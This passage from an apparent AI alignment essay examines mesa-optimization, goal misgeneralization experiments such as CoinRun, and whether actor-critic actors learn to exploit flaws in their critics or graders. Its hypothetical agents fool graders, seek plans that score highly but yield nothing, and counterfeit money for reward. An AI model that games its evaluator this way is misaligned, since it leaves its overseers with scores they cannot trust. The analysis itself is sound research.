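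The actor performs one multiplication. It doesn't compare torques or predict the next tilt, so it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition. But a program that searched through thousands of torques and picked the same ones as the actor wouldn't keep the robot upright any better.

Steering well doesn't require choosing the best action. If the reward depends only on tilt, the best torque is −1.2 × tilt, which would straighten the robot in one step. The actor reliably brings the robot upright, even though the action it picks at every step scores below an accurate critic's maximum.

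### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller has any strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, such as thermostat-like rules or memorized responses. Effective mesa-searchers are therefore also mesa-controllers, but the term "mesa-controller" is mostly useful for models that steer without searching.

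One argument for the wider category is that safety depends on consequences. If a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally effective at causing the same harm, Demski considers them equally concerning. Another is that nobody knows where search ends. Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search, through search guided by rules of thumb, to methods such as Newton's, which needs only a few iterations. It then moves to solutions by calculus, which need no iteration, then decision trees, and finally lookup tables. For example, a program could maximize the critic from the earlier worked example, −(a − s²)², by setting its slope to zero and solving for a = s². It would find the exact maximum without trying any candidates, yet most people would call that optimization. Demski proposes including the whole continuum.

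Richard Ngo objected that the definition then covers any highly competent policy, so "competent policy" would do as a name. Demski accepted part of this and added the condition that a mesa-controller must not be "totally myopic". A system that answers each question without regard to later effects isn't steering the world anywhere, even if its answers are bad. But Demski didn't define "totally myopic", and the balancing robot shows why that is hard. Training with γ = 0 is as myopic as possible, because later rewards count for nothing. If each step's reward depends on the tilt at the end of that step, an actor trained this way would still learn to straighten the robot at once and would keep it upright indefinitely, which is better steering than the actor above manages.

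### Two kinds of analysis

*Selection vs Control* also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. For example, one can analyse a chess program from inside, by looking at which moves it compares and how it scores them, or from outside, by measuring how well it does in real games. The inside analysis is only as good as the program's model of the game, while the outside analysis is based on actual results.

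A coauthor of the 2019 paper endorsed this idea in a comment and linked it to the paper's terms. The inside analysis is meant to find a mesa-objective, the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among options, and the outside analysis is meant to find a behavioural objective, the objective the system appears to pursue.

The same author said the paper had focused on search because, in an unfamiliar situation, a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had little confidence in this argument, because a system might behave coherently in very many situations without searching. The author would have preferred a definition based on behaviour alone, since behaviour is what causes the harm, but neither the author nor the co-authors had been able to find one. Focusing on search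 was also practical. Reinforcement learning puts every trained policy in the role of a controller, so a definition based on control would make it hard to discuss policies that aren't optimizers.

The worry about unfamiliar situations partly applies to the balancing robot. The rule of −0.7 × tilt works from any angle only because the invented physics is so simple. On a real robot, the rule would fail beyond some angle, where a planner might find another way to recover, such as taking a step.

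Demski replied that some mesa-controllers could contain a model of the world and an explicit objective but still act by formula. Such systems might be simple enough for training to find. A safeguard that limited computation to prevent internal search would miss them, because they don't search. The paper's author doubted that formulas would be enough for harder tasks, such as a missile that must identify its own target and evade countermeasures. But the author acknowledged that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 well with no search built into their architecture. It was unknown whether they had learned to search using their memory, though the author thought it unlikely.

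### The behavioural objective of an actor

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, so an actor's behavioural objective is a reward function that makes its actions look optimal.

The objective that an actor maximizes may match neither the true reward nor the critic. The critic only estimates future reward and can be wrong, and the actor only approximates the critic's maximum. In the worked example, the actor with two weights (a = 3s − 2) matched the critic's best action in both training states but not in a new one. One objective it maximizes in every state is −(a − 3s + 2)², which nobody wrote into the reward or the critic.

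That objective only restates the actor's formula, which exposes a weakness in the concept. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, any system maximizes an objective that gives 1 for doing what the system does and 0 for anything else, so even a brick would count as a perfect optimizer. A behavioural objective is useful only if it is simpler than a full description of the behaviour and helps us predict what the system will do next. "Keep the robot upright" is useful because it helps us predict the response to pushes that nobody has tried.

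Even useful objectives may not be unique. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical framework for attributing goals to physical systems, and this framework allows several consistent interpretations of the same system. In Hubinger's maze example, "reach the exit" and "reach the green arrow" explain the behaviour in training equally well.

### Pursuing the wrong outcome without search

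Matthew Barnett used a similar ambiguity to argue that a system doesn't need internal search to pursue the wrong outcome competently. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a "switch case" agent, which identifies the state of the world and carries out the response listed for that state. Barnett's example is a simulated lunar lander whose landing pad is always red in training. What really marks the pad is a pair of flags, but the agent can learn to look for red ground instead:

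- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50.
- If it is to the right, run the left at 50 and the right at 45.
- If it is directly below, run both at 35.

If the landing pad is blue and a crater is red, this agent will steer skilfully into the crater. One could say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, or that its goal is to reach red ground. Barnett regards both as ways for people to model the agent. The agent located the red ground correctly, so more accurate information about the world wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

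Evan Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with an objective that depends on the case. Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Any objective invented for this person to maximize would explain nothing beyond what the instructions already explain. The disagreement matters for inspecting networks because Barnett expects tools that look for a search and its objective to fail on switch-case agents. Hubinger thought a fixed list of cases would be easy to interpret and was more worried about objectives that change in response to the agent's own optimization.

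Later experiments support the claim that a network with no built-in search can competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained feedforward networks with PPO to play simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

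A third game adapted an idea of Barnett's. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward. Barnett had discussed a feedforward network with a similar habit in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, and judged that it was "just applying a heuristic".

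Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and critic in CoinRun had learned different proxies for the coin. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value a location. This is direct evidence that an actor's behavioural objective can differ from both the reward and the critic. But the agent was trained with PPO, which doesn't update the actor along the critic's gradient, so an actor trained with DDPG might stay closer to its critic.

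These experiments identify goals from behaviour, so they don't rule out a small search inside the networks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also drops the 2019 paper's assumptions about internal structure, and extends the idea to systems trained without reinforcement learning. Knowing what a network learned to pursue is apparently enough to predict this type of failure.

It is less clear how capable a system without search could become. Barnett imagined a switch-case agent with subroutines that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris, but a commenter pointed out that finding a route involves search. Barnett replied that the fault would still lie in the outer list of cases rather than the search. His reply is a fair defence of the claim about where failures come from, but it assumes that the capable version searches. Hubinger thought that capabilities robust enough to be seriously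 dangerous probably need optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain".

Demski raises another difficulty for the control view. If a network has learned one harmful behaviour as a rule of thumb, there is little reason to expect its other behaviours to be harmful in the same direction. It is easier to explain why a network systematically pursues a wrong goal if it represents that goal somewhere and works out its behaviour from it. Demski therefore thinks an explicitly represented objective, with or without search, might be the more practical criterion, but still regards harmful mesa-control as the general thing to prevent.

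### Bottle caps, thermostats and lookup tables

A definition of optimization that ignores internal structure risks including too much. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticizes definitions that say a system optimizes an objective when the objective is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Under such a definition, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would escape without it. Filan's liver likewise optimizes Filan's bank balance, because Filan could not earn money without a liver. Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs.

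Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example, excludes the cap for a different reason. It has no meaningful sensors or actuators, so nothing it does depends on where the water is. A thermostat does respond to what it senses, and Demski is willing to count it as a simple controller. The balancing actor is like the thermostat because it also responds to what it senses.

A lookup table that listed the right torque for every tilt would also count as optimization, because the robot would behave the same. This follows from the control view, and Demski accepts it. In practice, few policies could be such tables. A robot with four state variables, each divided into 100 levels, would need 100 million entries. A trained network has to compress, and how it compresses determines what it does in states that were not in its training data.

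Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives a more exact test. An optimizing system is one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The bottle cap fails because a water molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't return. Billiard balls fail too, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A growing tree passes, and so does the balancing robot, at least for pushes it can recover from.

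Flint applies the test only to whole systems. The robot, its surroundings and the actor together form an optimizing system, but Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is doing the optimizing. A robot can at least be divided into a part that steers and a part that is steered, which isn't possible with a tree. Systems also differ in how easily a tiny change can give them a new target. An actor is easy to redirect if it receives the desired position as part of its input, but not if its target is spread across its weights.

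Under this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system. Flint accepts this but calls the ball a weak optimizing system, since a simple barrier would stop it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on theories of agency, objects to definitions this broad. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show stable behaviour, and if any preferred state that an observer can identify is enough for agency, the concept no longer distinguishes between them. This objection is stronger against calling the actor an agent than against saying that it steers.

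### Measuring control without an agreed baseline

Demski suggests that someone could invent a measure of "control power" that scores bottle caps very low and thermostat-like systems high, but doesn't give a formula. Measuring the power of a selection process is fairly objective, because the options and the score are explicit and an observer can compare the output with a randomly chosen option. A controller takes only one path, so an observer has to decide what else could have happened.

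That decision can greatly change the answer. Suppose the balancing robot is at 8 degrees and the actor's torque of −5.6 brings it to 4. We can apply Yudkowsky's idea by finding the share of alternatives that would have done at least as well and counting one bit for each halving. If the alternatives are torques spread evenly between −10 and 10, the share is 22 percent, which gives the actor 2.2 bits. If they run only from −6 to 6, the share is 3 percent, and the same torque gets 4.9 bits. If the actor is instead compared with a well-tuned controller that always does better, it gets zero bits.

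Removing the system and seeing what happens doesn't settle whether it is optimizing, either. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while a much stronger player stands by, ready to take over if Filan disappears. Removing Filan would make a win more likely, yet Filan is plainly trying to win. Similarly, removing a robot's actor would improve its balance if a better backup controller took over.

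Flint's test needs no such comparison, but someone still has to choose which disturbances count and how small the target set must be. Langosco and colleagues take another approach, adapted from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of an observed path:

agent: sum over reward functions R of [ probability of the path given R × prior of R ]

device: sum over fixed policies d of [ probability of the path given d × prior of d ]

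The policy counts as goal-directed if the agent total is higher on average than the device total. Suppose the goal "reach the right-hand end" has a prior of 0.01 and gives a path a probability of 0.5, while a fixed rule has a prior of 0.001 and gives the path a probability of 1. If these are the only candidates, multiplying each prior by its probability gives an agent total of 0.005 and a device total of 0.001, so the policy counts as an agent. If the rule's prior were 0.01 instead, the device total would be 0.01 and the policy would count as a device. The method worked in a small grid world, but its result depends on the choice of priors, which now plays the role of the baseline.

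*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this can't be avoided, because whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on a reference point that someone has to choose. Demski had similarly written that one can measure a controller's optimization against different objectives, none of which is the correct one. The choice of reference point matters less for comparing two actors than for deciding whether either is an optimizer. Once engineers agree on a reward and a set of pushes, they can count how often each robot recovers, and the result will be objective.

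## The dispute over whether an actor aims at its critic's score

Training pushed the balancing robot's actor toward torques that its critic scored highly, and the actor now keeps the robot upright. While the critic is accurate, "it aims at balance" and "it aims at a high score" predict the same behaviour. But if the critic wrongly gives its highest score to a torque that tips the robot over, the actor should output that torque if it aims at a high score, but not if it aims at balance.

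Whether an actor aims at its critic's score is a separate question from whether it searches. A planner could search for ways to keep a robot upright without using a critic. A single-pass actor could fit its critic so closely that it outputs the top-scoring action in every state, including states where the critic's scores are wrong.

### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against a design that several alignment proposals share. An actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the developers try to make the actor aim for the highest possible score. For example, if the developers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. No grader is right about every possible plan, so some plans will get an enormous estimate and produce no diamonds. An actor whose goal is a high estimate has an incentive to look for those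 plans. In Turner's view, diamonds matter to such an actor only as one way of raising the estimate, so its goal isn't even approximately to make diamonds.

The problem grows with the number of plans. Suppose every plan has a true value of zero and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10 grades will average about 1.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, even though every plan is worthless. Turner is about 95 percent confident that developers won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He expects fooled graders to cause much less trouble when the actor can choose from only a small set of actions.

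Turner compares two imaginary children. One cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains whenever he can fool her. The first child can still make mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner accepted the example but replied that this child isn't looking for plans that fool him.

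The argument concerns the actor's goal, and Turner stresses that training an actor with a grader doesn't by itself make it aim for a high grade. If developers give an agent a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the diamond. The agent might end up seeking diamonds, shiny objects or something else. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing their number of descendants.

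Choosing between plans doesn't give an agent the goal of maximizing its critic's score either. Someone who thinks of three routes to a shop and takes the one that feels best is trying to reach the shop, not to find the route that would produce the strongest possible feeling of approval. Another commenter objected that an agent choosing among a few plans can still choose one that fools its own judgement, as people do when they invent or join cults. Turner agreed that the risk exists, but thought it much smaller for an agent that tries to avoid such plans than for one that tries to find them.

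A DDPG actor's training resembles the design Turner criticizes, since every update to its weights is meant to raise the critic's score. But that doesn't settle what the actor aims at, according to Turner's clarification.

### The exchange about ActorCriticBot

Two participants in a 2023 forum discussion argued about this case. They began with the broader question of whether an AI's value function must be accurate even in situations chosen to exploit its errors. One, the optimist, thought an agent would have no particular reason to seek out such situations. The other, the pessimist, thought a capable agent would find them because they score so well. They then named specific designs to avoid misunderstanding each other.

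ThermodynamicBot considers possible futures h and samples one with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / (sum of exp(U(h′)/T) over all futures h′)

where U is the value the agent assigns to a future and T is a small number. The smaller T is, the more the bot concentrates on the highest values. Both participants accepted that this bot would need a U without exploitable errors, although the optimist doubted that anyone could build a capable agent this way. The distribution that a soft actor-critic actor learns to approximate has the same form, with actions in place of futures. The dispute is therefore about whether the danger remains when a network learns to approximate the result of such a calculation and no longer performs it.

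In the ActorCriticBot design, gradients flow from the critic into the actor, as in DDPG. The optimist argued that the critic optimizes this actor, but the actor doesn't optimize for the critic's output. When the actor decides, it responds to features of its situation rather than estimating how the critic would score each plan and picking the best. It learned to respond to those features because they led to positive feedback in training.

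The optimist gave the example of a bot that is paid for finishing tasks. Suppose its critic would mistakenly score "I made counterfeit money" at least as highly as "I got money for doing the task". If the bot never reached a situation with counterfeit money in training, the critic never scored one, and no gradient strengthened a tendency to counterfeit. The bot learned to finish tasks because it was paid for that in training, and the critic's mistake had no effect on the actor.

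The pessimist replied that even ActorCriticBot is "trying" to approximate the argmax, and that training it to minimal loss would turn it into an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option. The actor would also pick up the critic's flaws through the gradients. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the gradients will be steeper for actions that get blue ones, and the actor will probably develop internal circuits that respond to blue. In a new environment with a bucket of blue paint, a sufficiently intelligent and flexible actor might paint diamonds blue. The pessimist accepted that the actor would copy the critic imperfectly and miss some harmful plans, but saw no reason to expect it to miss all of them.

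Some of this disagreement is only about what it means to say an actor is "trying" to find the critic's maximum. A DDPG actor's loss is the critic's score with its sign reversed, averaged over states from the replay buffer. If its network is flexible enough, an actor with minimal loss outputs the best-scoring action in those states, but it could output any action in other states. In the worked example, the actor a = 3s − 2 had minimal loss in both training states but missed the critic's maximum in a third state. The pessimist's claim about minimal loss is true of that actor in the training states, and the optimist's claim that it doesn't consult the critic is true in every state.

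Other claims in the exchange are testable. Researchers can check whether a critic's errors about things the agent never experienced affect the actor, whether this depends on how the gradient is computed, and whether an actor in a new situation takes the action its critic would score highest.

### Untried actions and unvisited states

The counterfeit money argument assumes that the critic gives feedback only on what the agent has experienced. That isn't true of actions in the deterministic policy gradient. Each update takes its states from the buffer but its actions from the current actor, and if the agent has never tried those actions in those states, the critic's slope there is an extrapolation from other experience.

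A one-step problem with a single state shows the effect. Suppose the true value of an action is −(a − 1)², so the best action is 1, and the actor already outputs it. The critic has the right shape but adds an error of 0.8a:

critic's score = −(a − 1)² + 0.8a

At a = 1 the true slope is zero, but the critic's slope is 0.8, so updates raise the action until it reaches 1.4, where the critic's slope is zero. The true value has then fallen from 0 to −0.16. The actor has reproduced the critic's error, and would do so even if the agent had never tried an action above 1.

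This supports the pessimist, because the actor can receive a gradient even when it lacks the relevant experience. But the optimist is still right about unvisited states. The buffer doesn't contain them, so no update uses the critic's slope there, however wrong its scores are. The actor's behavior in those states depends on how it generalizes from the states it trained on.

| | Deterministic policy gradient | Plain policy gradient |
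|---|---|---|
| Tried action, visited state | The critic's slope counts when the actor outputs the action | The return that followed the action counts |
| Untried action, visited state | The critic's slope counts when the actor outputs the action | No direct feedback |
| Any action, unvisited state | No direct feedback | No direct feedback |

With continuous states and actions, an agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. "Unvisited" and "untried" therefore have to mean far from anything in the buffer, which is a matter of degree.

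Whether an actor learns to counterfeit money could depend on which states the agent has visited. Suppose the agent has often stood beside a printing press but has never printed banknotes. The critic takes only the present state and the action as input, so it can assign a score to printing banknotes even though the agent has never seen the result. If that score is too high, and scores rise steadily from the actor's current action to printing banknotes, the updates will move the actor toward printing them. If scores dip along the way, the actor may stop at a local maximum. But if the agent has never been near a printing press, the replay buffer holds no states from which the actor could learn to do this.

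Errors can also spread backward through visited states. The critic's target for an action includes its score for the actor's action in the next state, which may be untried too. If the critic overrates that next action, the target will also be too high. The actor can then learn to approach a state because the critic overrates an action the agent has never tried there.

New data can correct such errors, and it also brings new states into the buffer. In the one-step example, the agent would try 1.4 and get −0.16 where the critic predicted 0.96, and the critic's error would start to shrink. This requires the reward to be right. If the reward function also rewards counterfeit money like real money, the new data will reinforce the mistake. The optimist expected any competitive advanced agent to keep updating its policy and value function after deployment, so for such an agent, the protection that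 comes from not having visited a state is only temporary.

### Gradients from a critic and gradients from returns

The pessimist sharply contrasted ActorCriticBot with PolicyGradientBot, which learns from rewards by a plain policy gradient. Gradients that pass through a critic carry much more information, so the actor needs less experience, but some of that information is about the critic's weaknesses. PolicyGradientBot could also end up misaligned, but the pessimist saw its training as closer to training the policy directly, and thought this method was too slow and noisy to produce very capable agents. The optimist answered that the source of the gradients made almost no difference to the argument, and that variants of policy gradients had produced impressive results.

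In the one-step example it does make a difference. A plain policy gradient doesn't use the critic, so the critic's error of 0.8a has no effect on it. It samples actions at random around its current average and makes each one more likely in proportion to the return that followed. If the average is 1, it might try 0.9 and 1.1. Both have a true value of −0.01, so the update favors neither and the average stays at 1.

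But this contrast applies only to errors in a critic. If a flawed grader supplies the reward, as when a reward model scores a language model's answers, a plain policy gradient will reinforce any answer the grader scores too highly, though only after the model has produced it. A deterministic policy gradient, by contrast, can move toward an action that has never been sampled. PPO falls in between, because its critic estimates rewards beyond the collected experience but doesn't supply a slope with respect to the action.

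As an analogy, the optimist in the same exchange imagined drawing 10,000 pictures from a generative model and keeping the five that a face classifier scored highest. The optimist bet that these would still be faces, even if the classifier had serious flaws, because the generator would rarely produce anything strange enough to exploit them. The pessimist agreed, but expected that a generator trained using the gradients of the classifier's score would learn to produce pictures that fool the classifier. The optimist called this description reasonable.

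A DDPG actor learns in the second way, from the score's gradient. The generator in the pessimist's version had a second network that pushed its outputs to be realistic, but standard DDPG has no equivalent that keeps actions close to those in the data. The analogy therefore supports the pessimist on untried actions. Researchers have measured how much real actors exploit their critics.

### Inheriting an error and pursuing a score

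In the blue diamonds example, an actor could inherit the critic's error by learning to prefer blue things, without aiming at a high score. To tell the two apart, suppose the critic overrates green diamonds even more than blue ones, and nothing like a green diamond appeared in training. In a new environment, an actor that had only inherited the preference for blue would still go for blue diamonds, while one that aimed at the score and could estimate it accurately would switch to green.

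Turner's argument is about the actor that would switch, which is dangerous because it can find flaws in the critic that never came up in training, and there could be a huge number of these. The actor that learned from the critic to favor blue is affected only by flaws that reached it through gradients, though these can still do plenty of harm. The optimist and the pessimist could therefore both be right, since the critic's flaws can carry over to the actor even if the actor doesn't aim at the critic's score.

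The closest existing experiment is the CoinRun study by Langosco and colleagues, in which the coin lay beside the right-hand wall throughout training. The researchers first compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest when the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed through it, so an actor that followed the critic should have stayed there, or come back after passing through. But the trained actor kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

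This is good evidence that an actor can depart from its critic in a new situation, but weaker evidence about ActorCriticBot. The tested agent learned by PPO, so its actor had less opportunity to learn what the critic scores highly. The space beyond the wall was also an unvisited state, where the optimist's argument is strongest. A fairer test of the pessimist's view would train a DDPG actor on a critic with a known flaw, then place it in new states where the critic's highest-scoring action differs from the actor's inherited habit.

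Later work on goal misgeneralization has concentrated on which situations the agent trains in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximizing average return over a distribution of environments with minimizing worst-case expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. The paper proves that a policy that approximately maximizes the average can still pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that approximately minimizes the worst-case regret can't. In grid-world experiments, methods that select training environments by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. Applied to counterfeit money, this suggests that the rarity of a situation in training protects less than the optimist's argument implies, because an actor that hasn't learned to counterfeit may not have learned to avoid it either.

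The pessimist had another reason to expect an actor to search for flaws in its critic. Suppose the actor finds and exploits an error in the critic about every 100 training steps, and people need another 50 steps to correct it. Because the correction changes the critic rather than the actor, the pessimist thought nothing would directly weaken the actor's habit of trying strange things, and the occasional success might sustain it. The optimist answered that useful habits would be reinforced more steadily and would gradually replace it.

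In DDPG, once the critic stops overrating an action, its gradient points away from that action, and the next updates move the actor back. A general tendency to find the critic's flaws would have to persist through these corrections, and a small single-pass actor has no obvious way to find the next flaw because it can't query the critic. Such a tendency is more plausible in a large network with memory. Researchers could test for it by correcting a critic repeatedly and checking whether its actor finds new flaws faster than an actor trained on an accurate critic.

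### Which system has the goal

Much of the remaining dispute depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, as a formal definition of agency shows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. By the same reasoning, a training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't.

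Kenton and colleagues apply this to an actor and critic that face a single decision. They assume that the actor's utility is the critic's score for the action it takes, and that the critic's utility is highest when its score matches the actual reward:

actor's utility = Q(A)

critic's utility = −(R − Q(A))²

Suppose the critic scores "left" at 3 and "right" at 5, so the actor chooses right. Someone then changes the environment so that left gives a reward of 5 and right gives 3. The actor still chooses right if the critic's scores stay fixed, but it chooses left if the critic relearns and the scores swap. The actor responds to the environment only through the critic, which is a precise sense in which it aims at the critic's score. But the researchers assumed that aim when they built the model, so the example can't show that a real actor has it. The "actor" here also includes the process that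 adapts it, so the example doesn't affect the optimist's claim about how a trained network makes decisions.

The choice of boundary also affects safety analysis. Paul Christiano had questioned the reliability of a method for reading a system's incentives off a causal diagram. He pointed to an apparently reasonable diagram of the actor-critic system that treats only the critic as an agent. For that diagram, the method implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this plainly wrong, since the actor and critic together do try to influence both. They suggest also describing the pair more coarsely, as a single agent that chooses actions to get reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that this coarser description is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, and that the combined agent's utility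 equals the reward.

One can therefore say, without contradiction, that the adapting actor aims at the critic's score and that the pair aims at the reward. If the critic's score is wrong, the pair is mistaken about how to get reward, but the error is part of the actor's target. Both descriptions assume that the actor has fully adjusted to the critic's current scores. A real actor adjusts only through further training, and may be unable to adjust after training ends.

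## What happens when the critic changes after training

If someone replaces the critic after training and changes nothing else, a program that searches the critic's scores will use the new scores at its next decision, but a single-pass actor will behave as before.

### A new critic for the two-state example

The critic in the earlier example was −(a − s²)², and an actor of the form a = θs settled at θ = 1.8. If the critic changes to −(a + s²)², the best action becomes −s². A search immediately outputs −1 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, but the trained actor still outputs 1.8 and 3.6. The actor's amortization gap, which is how far its action scores below the best action, rises from 0.64 to 2.8² = 7.84 in state 1 and from 0.16 to 7.6² = 57.76 in state 2.

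More training fixes this. With the same step size of 0.1, the first update takes θ from 1.8 to 0, and the second takes it to −0.9. Each update halves the remaining distance to −1.8. At that value, the gaps are again 0.64 and 0.16. The actor follows the new critic only if training continues, and then only after a short delay.

Changing the critic after training shows only whether it still influences the actor's decisions. The test is unnecessary for a standard DDPG actor, because the code shows that the actor doesn't call the critic. It also can't rule out search within the actor, because a learned search would use an objective in the actor's own weights. The test is more informative for actors that do consult the critic, because they might ignore its output or follow it to worse actions.

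### An actor that reads the critic's gradient

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, designed an actor that keeps using the critic after training. They started by describing policy networks like SAC's as amortized optimizers, as Amos did two years later. Their name for a single-pass actor is "direct amortization", which is close to the opposite of Millidge's "direct optimization". They list three limits of such actors:

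- The output tends to fall short of the best one available.
- The actor gives one answer per state. If two quite different actions both score highly, a Gaussian actor can cover only one of them, so the agent explores less.
- The actor can't adapt to a new objective, because the objective's gradient reaches the network only after it has produced its output.

Their alternative gives the network the gradient while it is deciding. Let λ stand for the mean and spread of the action distribution, and J for the objective in the current state, which is the critic's expected score plus SAC's bonus for randomness. The two types of actor are then:

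single-pass: λ = f(s)

iterative: λ ← f(s, λ, slope of J with respect to λ), repeated several times

In every state, the iterative actor starts with λ set to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, then updates it over five rounds. In each round, the program uses the critic to estimate the slope of J with respect to λ, and gives the network this slope, the state and the current λ. For each component of λ, the network outputs a proposed value δ and a gate ω between 0 and 1. The new value is ω × λ + (1 − ω) × δ. For example, if the mean is 0.2, the proposal is 0.6 and the gate is 0.75, the mean moves to 0.3. After the last round, the program draws an action from the resulting distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise J, as in SAC, so the network learns how to use the critic's feedback to improve an action.

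The state is technically redundant as an input because J already depends on it, but including it can improve performance. With the state as an input, however, the network could learn good actions for each state and make little use of the slope. Replacing the critic would then barely change the network's behaviour. Reading the program therefore isn't enough to show that an iterative actor follows its critic.

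### Returns and amortization gaps

Marino and colleagues compared the two types of actor on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five random seeds per task. Both actors had two layers of 256 units and trained alongside two critics, as in SAC. The iterative actor earned at least as much reward as the single-pass actor on every task, and its results varied less between seeds. The actors were about equal on two simple pendulum tasks. However, the researchers tried two critic architectures for each type of actor and reported the better one, so the actors had critics of different designs on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two of the running tasks.

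Marino and colleagues estimated the amortization gap by taking 100 states that the agent had visited, running 100 steps of Adam on the objective J from the actor's output, and recording the improvement. The iterative actor had a smaller gap on average in every environment. Running it for ten rounds at evaluation, instead of the five used in training, reduced the gap further. They warn against reading too much into these comparisons, because each actor has its own critic and therefore its own objective, and the critics may be biased. The Adam search also starts from the actor's output, so it could miss a higher peak far away.

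Reducing the gap after training had little effect on performance. Fifty extra gradient steps at each decision didn't noticeably change how well the trained single-pass actor performed in the environment. Five extra rounds generally made no difference for the iterative actor either, though they slightly lowered its performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The gaps were small compared with J itself, and a higher score from an inaccurate critic doesn't necessarily mean more reward.

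The benefit came mainly during training. A more accurate optimizer takes the agent to the states and actions that the critic rates highest, and the resulting experience can correct the critic's errors. Agents that trained with more rounds per decision generally performed better and had smaller gaps.

The iterative actor also explored more widely. The researchers ran it ten times in each of a set of Walker2d states, and in some states the runs settled on clearly different actions. Each run ended in a Gaussian with one peak, but together the runs covered several good actions. To test whether this explained the higher returns, the researchers gave a single-pass actor a normalizing flow, a type of network that can represent distributions with several peaks. This eliminated the difference in returns on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. Even with one round per decision, the iterative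 actor beat the ordinary single-pass actor on Walker2d. The researchers concluded that the improvement came mainly from better exploration and partly from more accurate optimization.

Learning the update rule made the actor much faster than Adam and the cross-entropy method, which needed over ten times as many iterations to reach a comparable value of J. The learned update took about 1.15 times as long as Adam and 1.25 times as long as the cross-entropy method, apparently per iteration. The iterative actor still needs more computation than a single-pass actor, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

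### A stronger optimizer needs a more cautious critic

With SAC's default settings, the iterative actor made the critics overestimate returns more than the single-pass actor did. The researchers measured this by comparing the critics' scores for 100 randomly chosen actions with the returns that followed. The iterative agent's policy also changed faster during training.

The remedy was to penalize disagreement between the two critics more heavily. SAC uses the lower of their two scores in its training targets, which is the same as

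target score = mean of the two scores − β × their standard deviation

with β = 1. If the critics give an action 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the target score is 10. With β = 2.5 it falls to 7. Raising β to 2.5 reduced the iterative agent's overestimation and made its training more stable. Marino and colleagues used this value on every task except Hopper, where they used 1.5. They kept β at 1 when the agent was collecting data, so as not to discourage exploration. The single-pass actor stayed at 1 throughout, because a higher value hadn't helped it.

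The two agents therefore differed in their critics' caution as well as in their actors. That seems a fair way to compare the best version of each, but it means that replacing a single-pass actor with an iterative one does not by itself produce these results. Marino and colleagues expect any improved optimizer to have the same problem.

### Moving the iterative actor to a different critic

Two of their experiments come close to the changed-critic test. In the first, they plotted J over two components of the action, using critics trained with single-pass actors. The single-pass actor was usually near the best point but sometimes missed it. Iterative actors trained with other critics found the best point in every plotted example.

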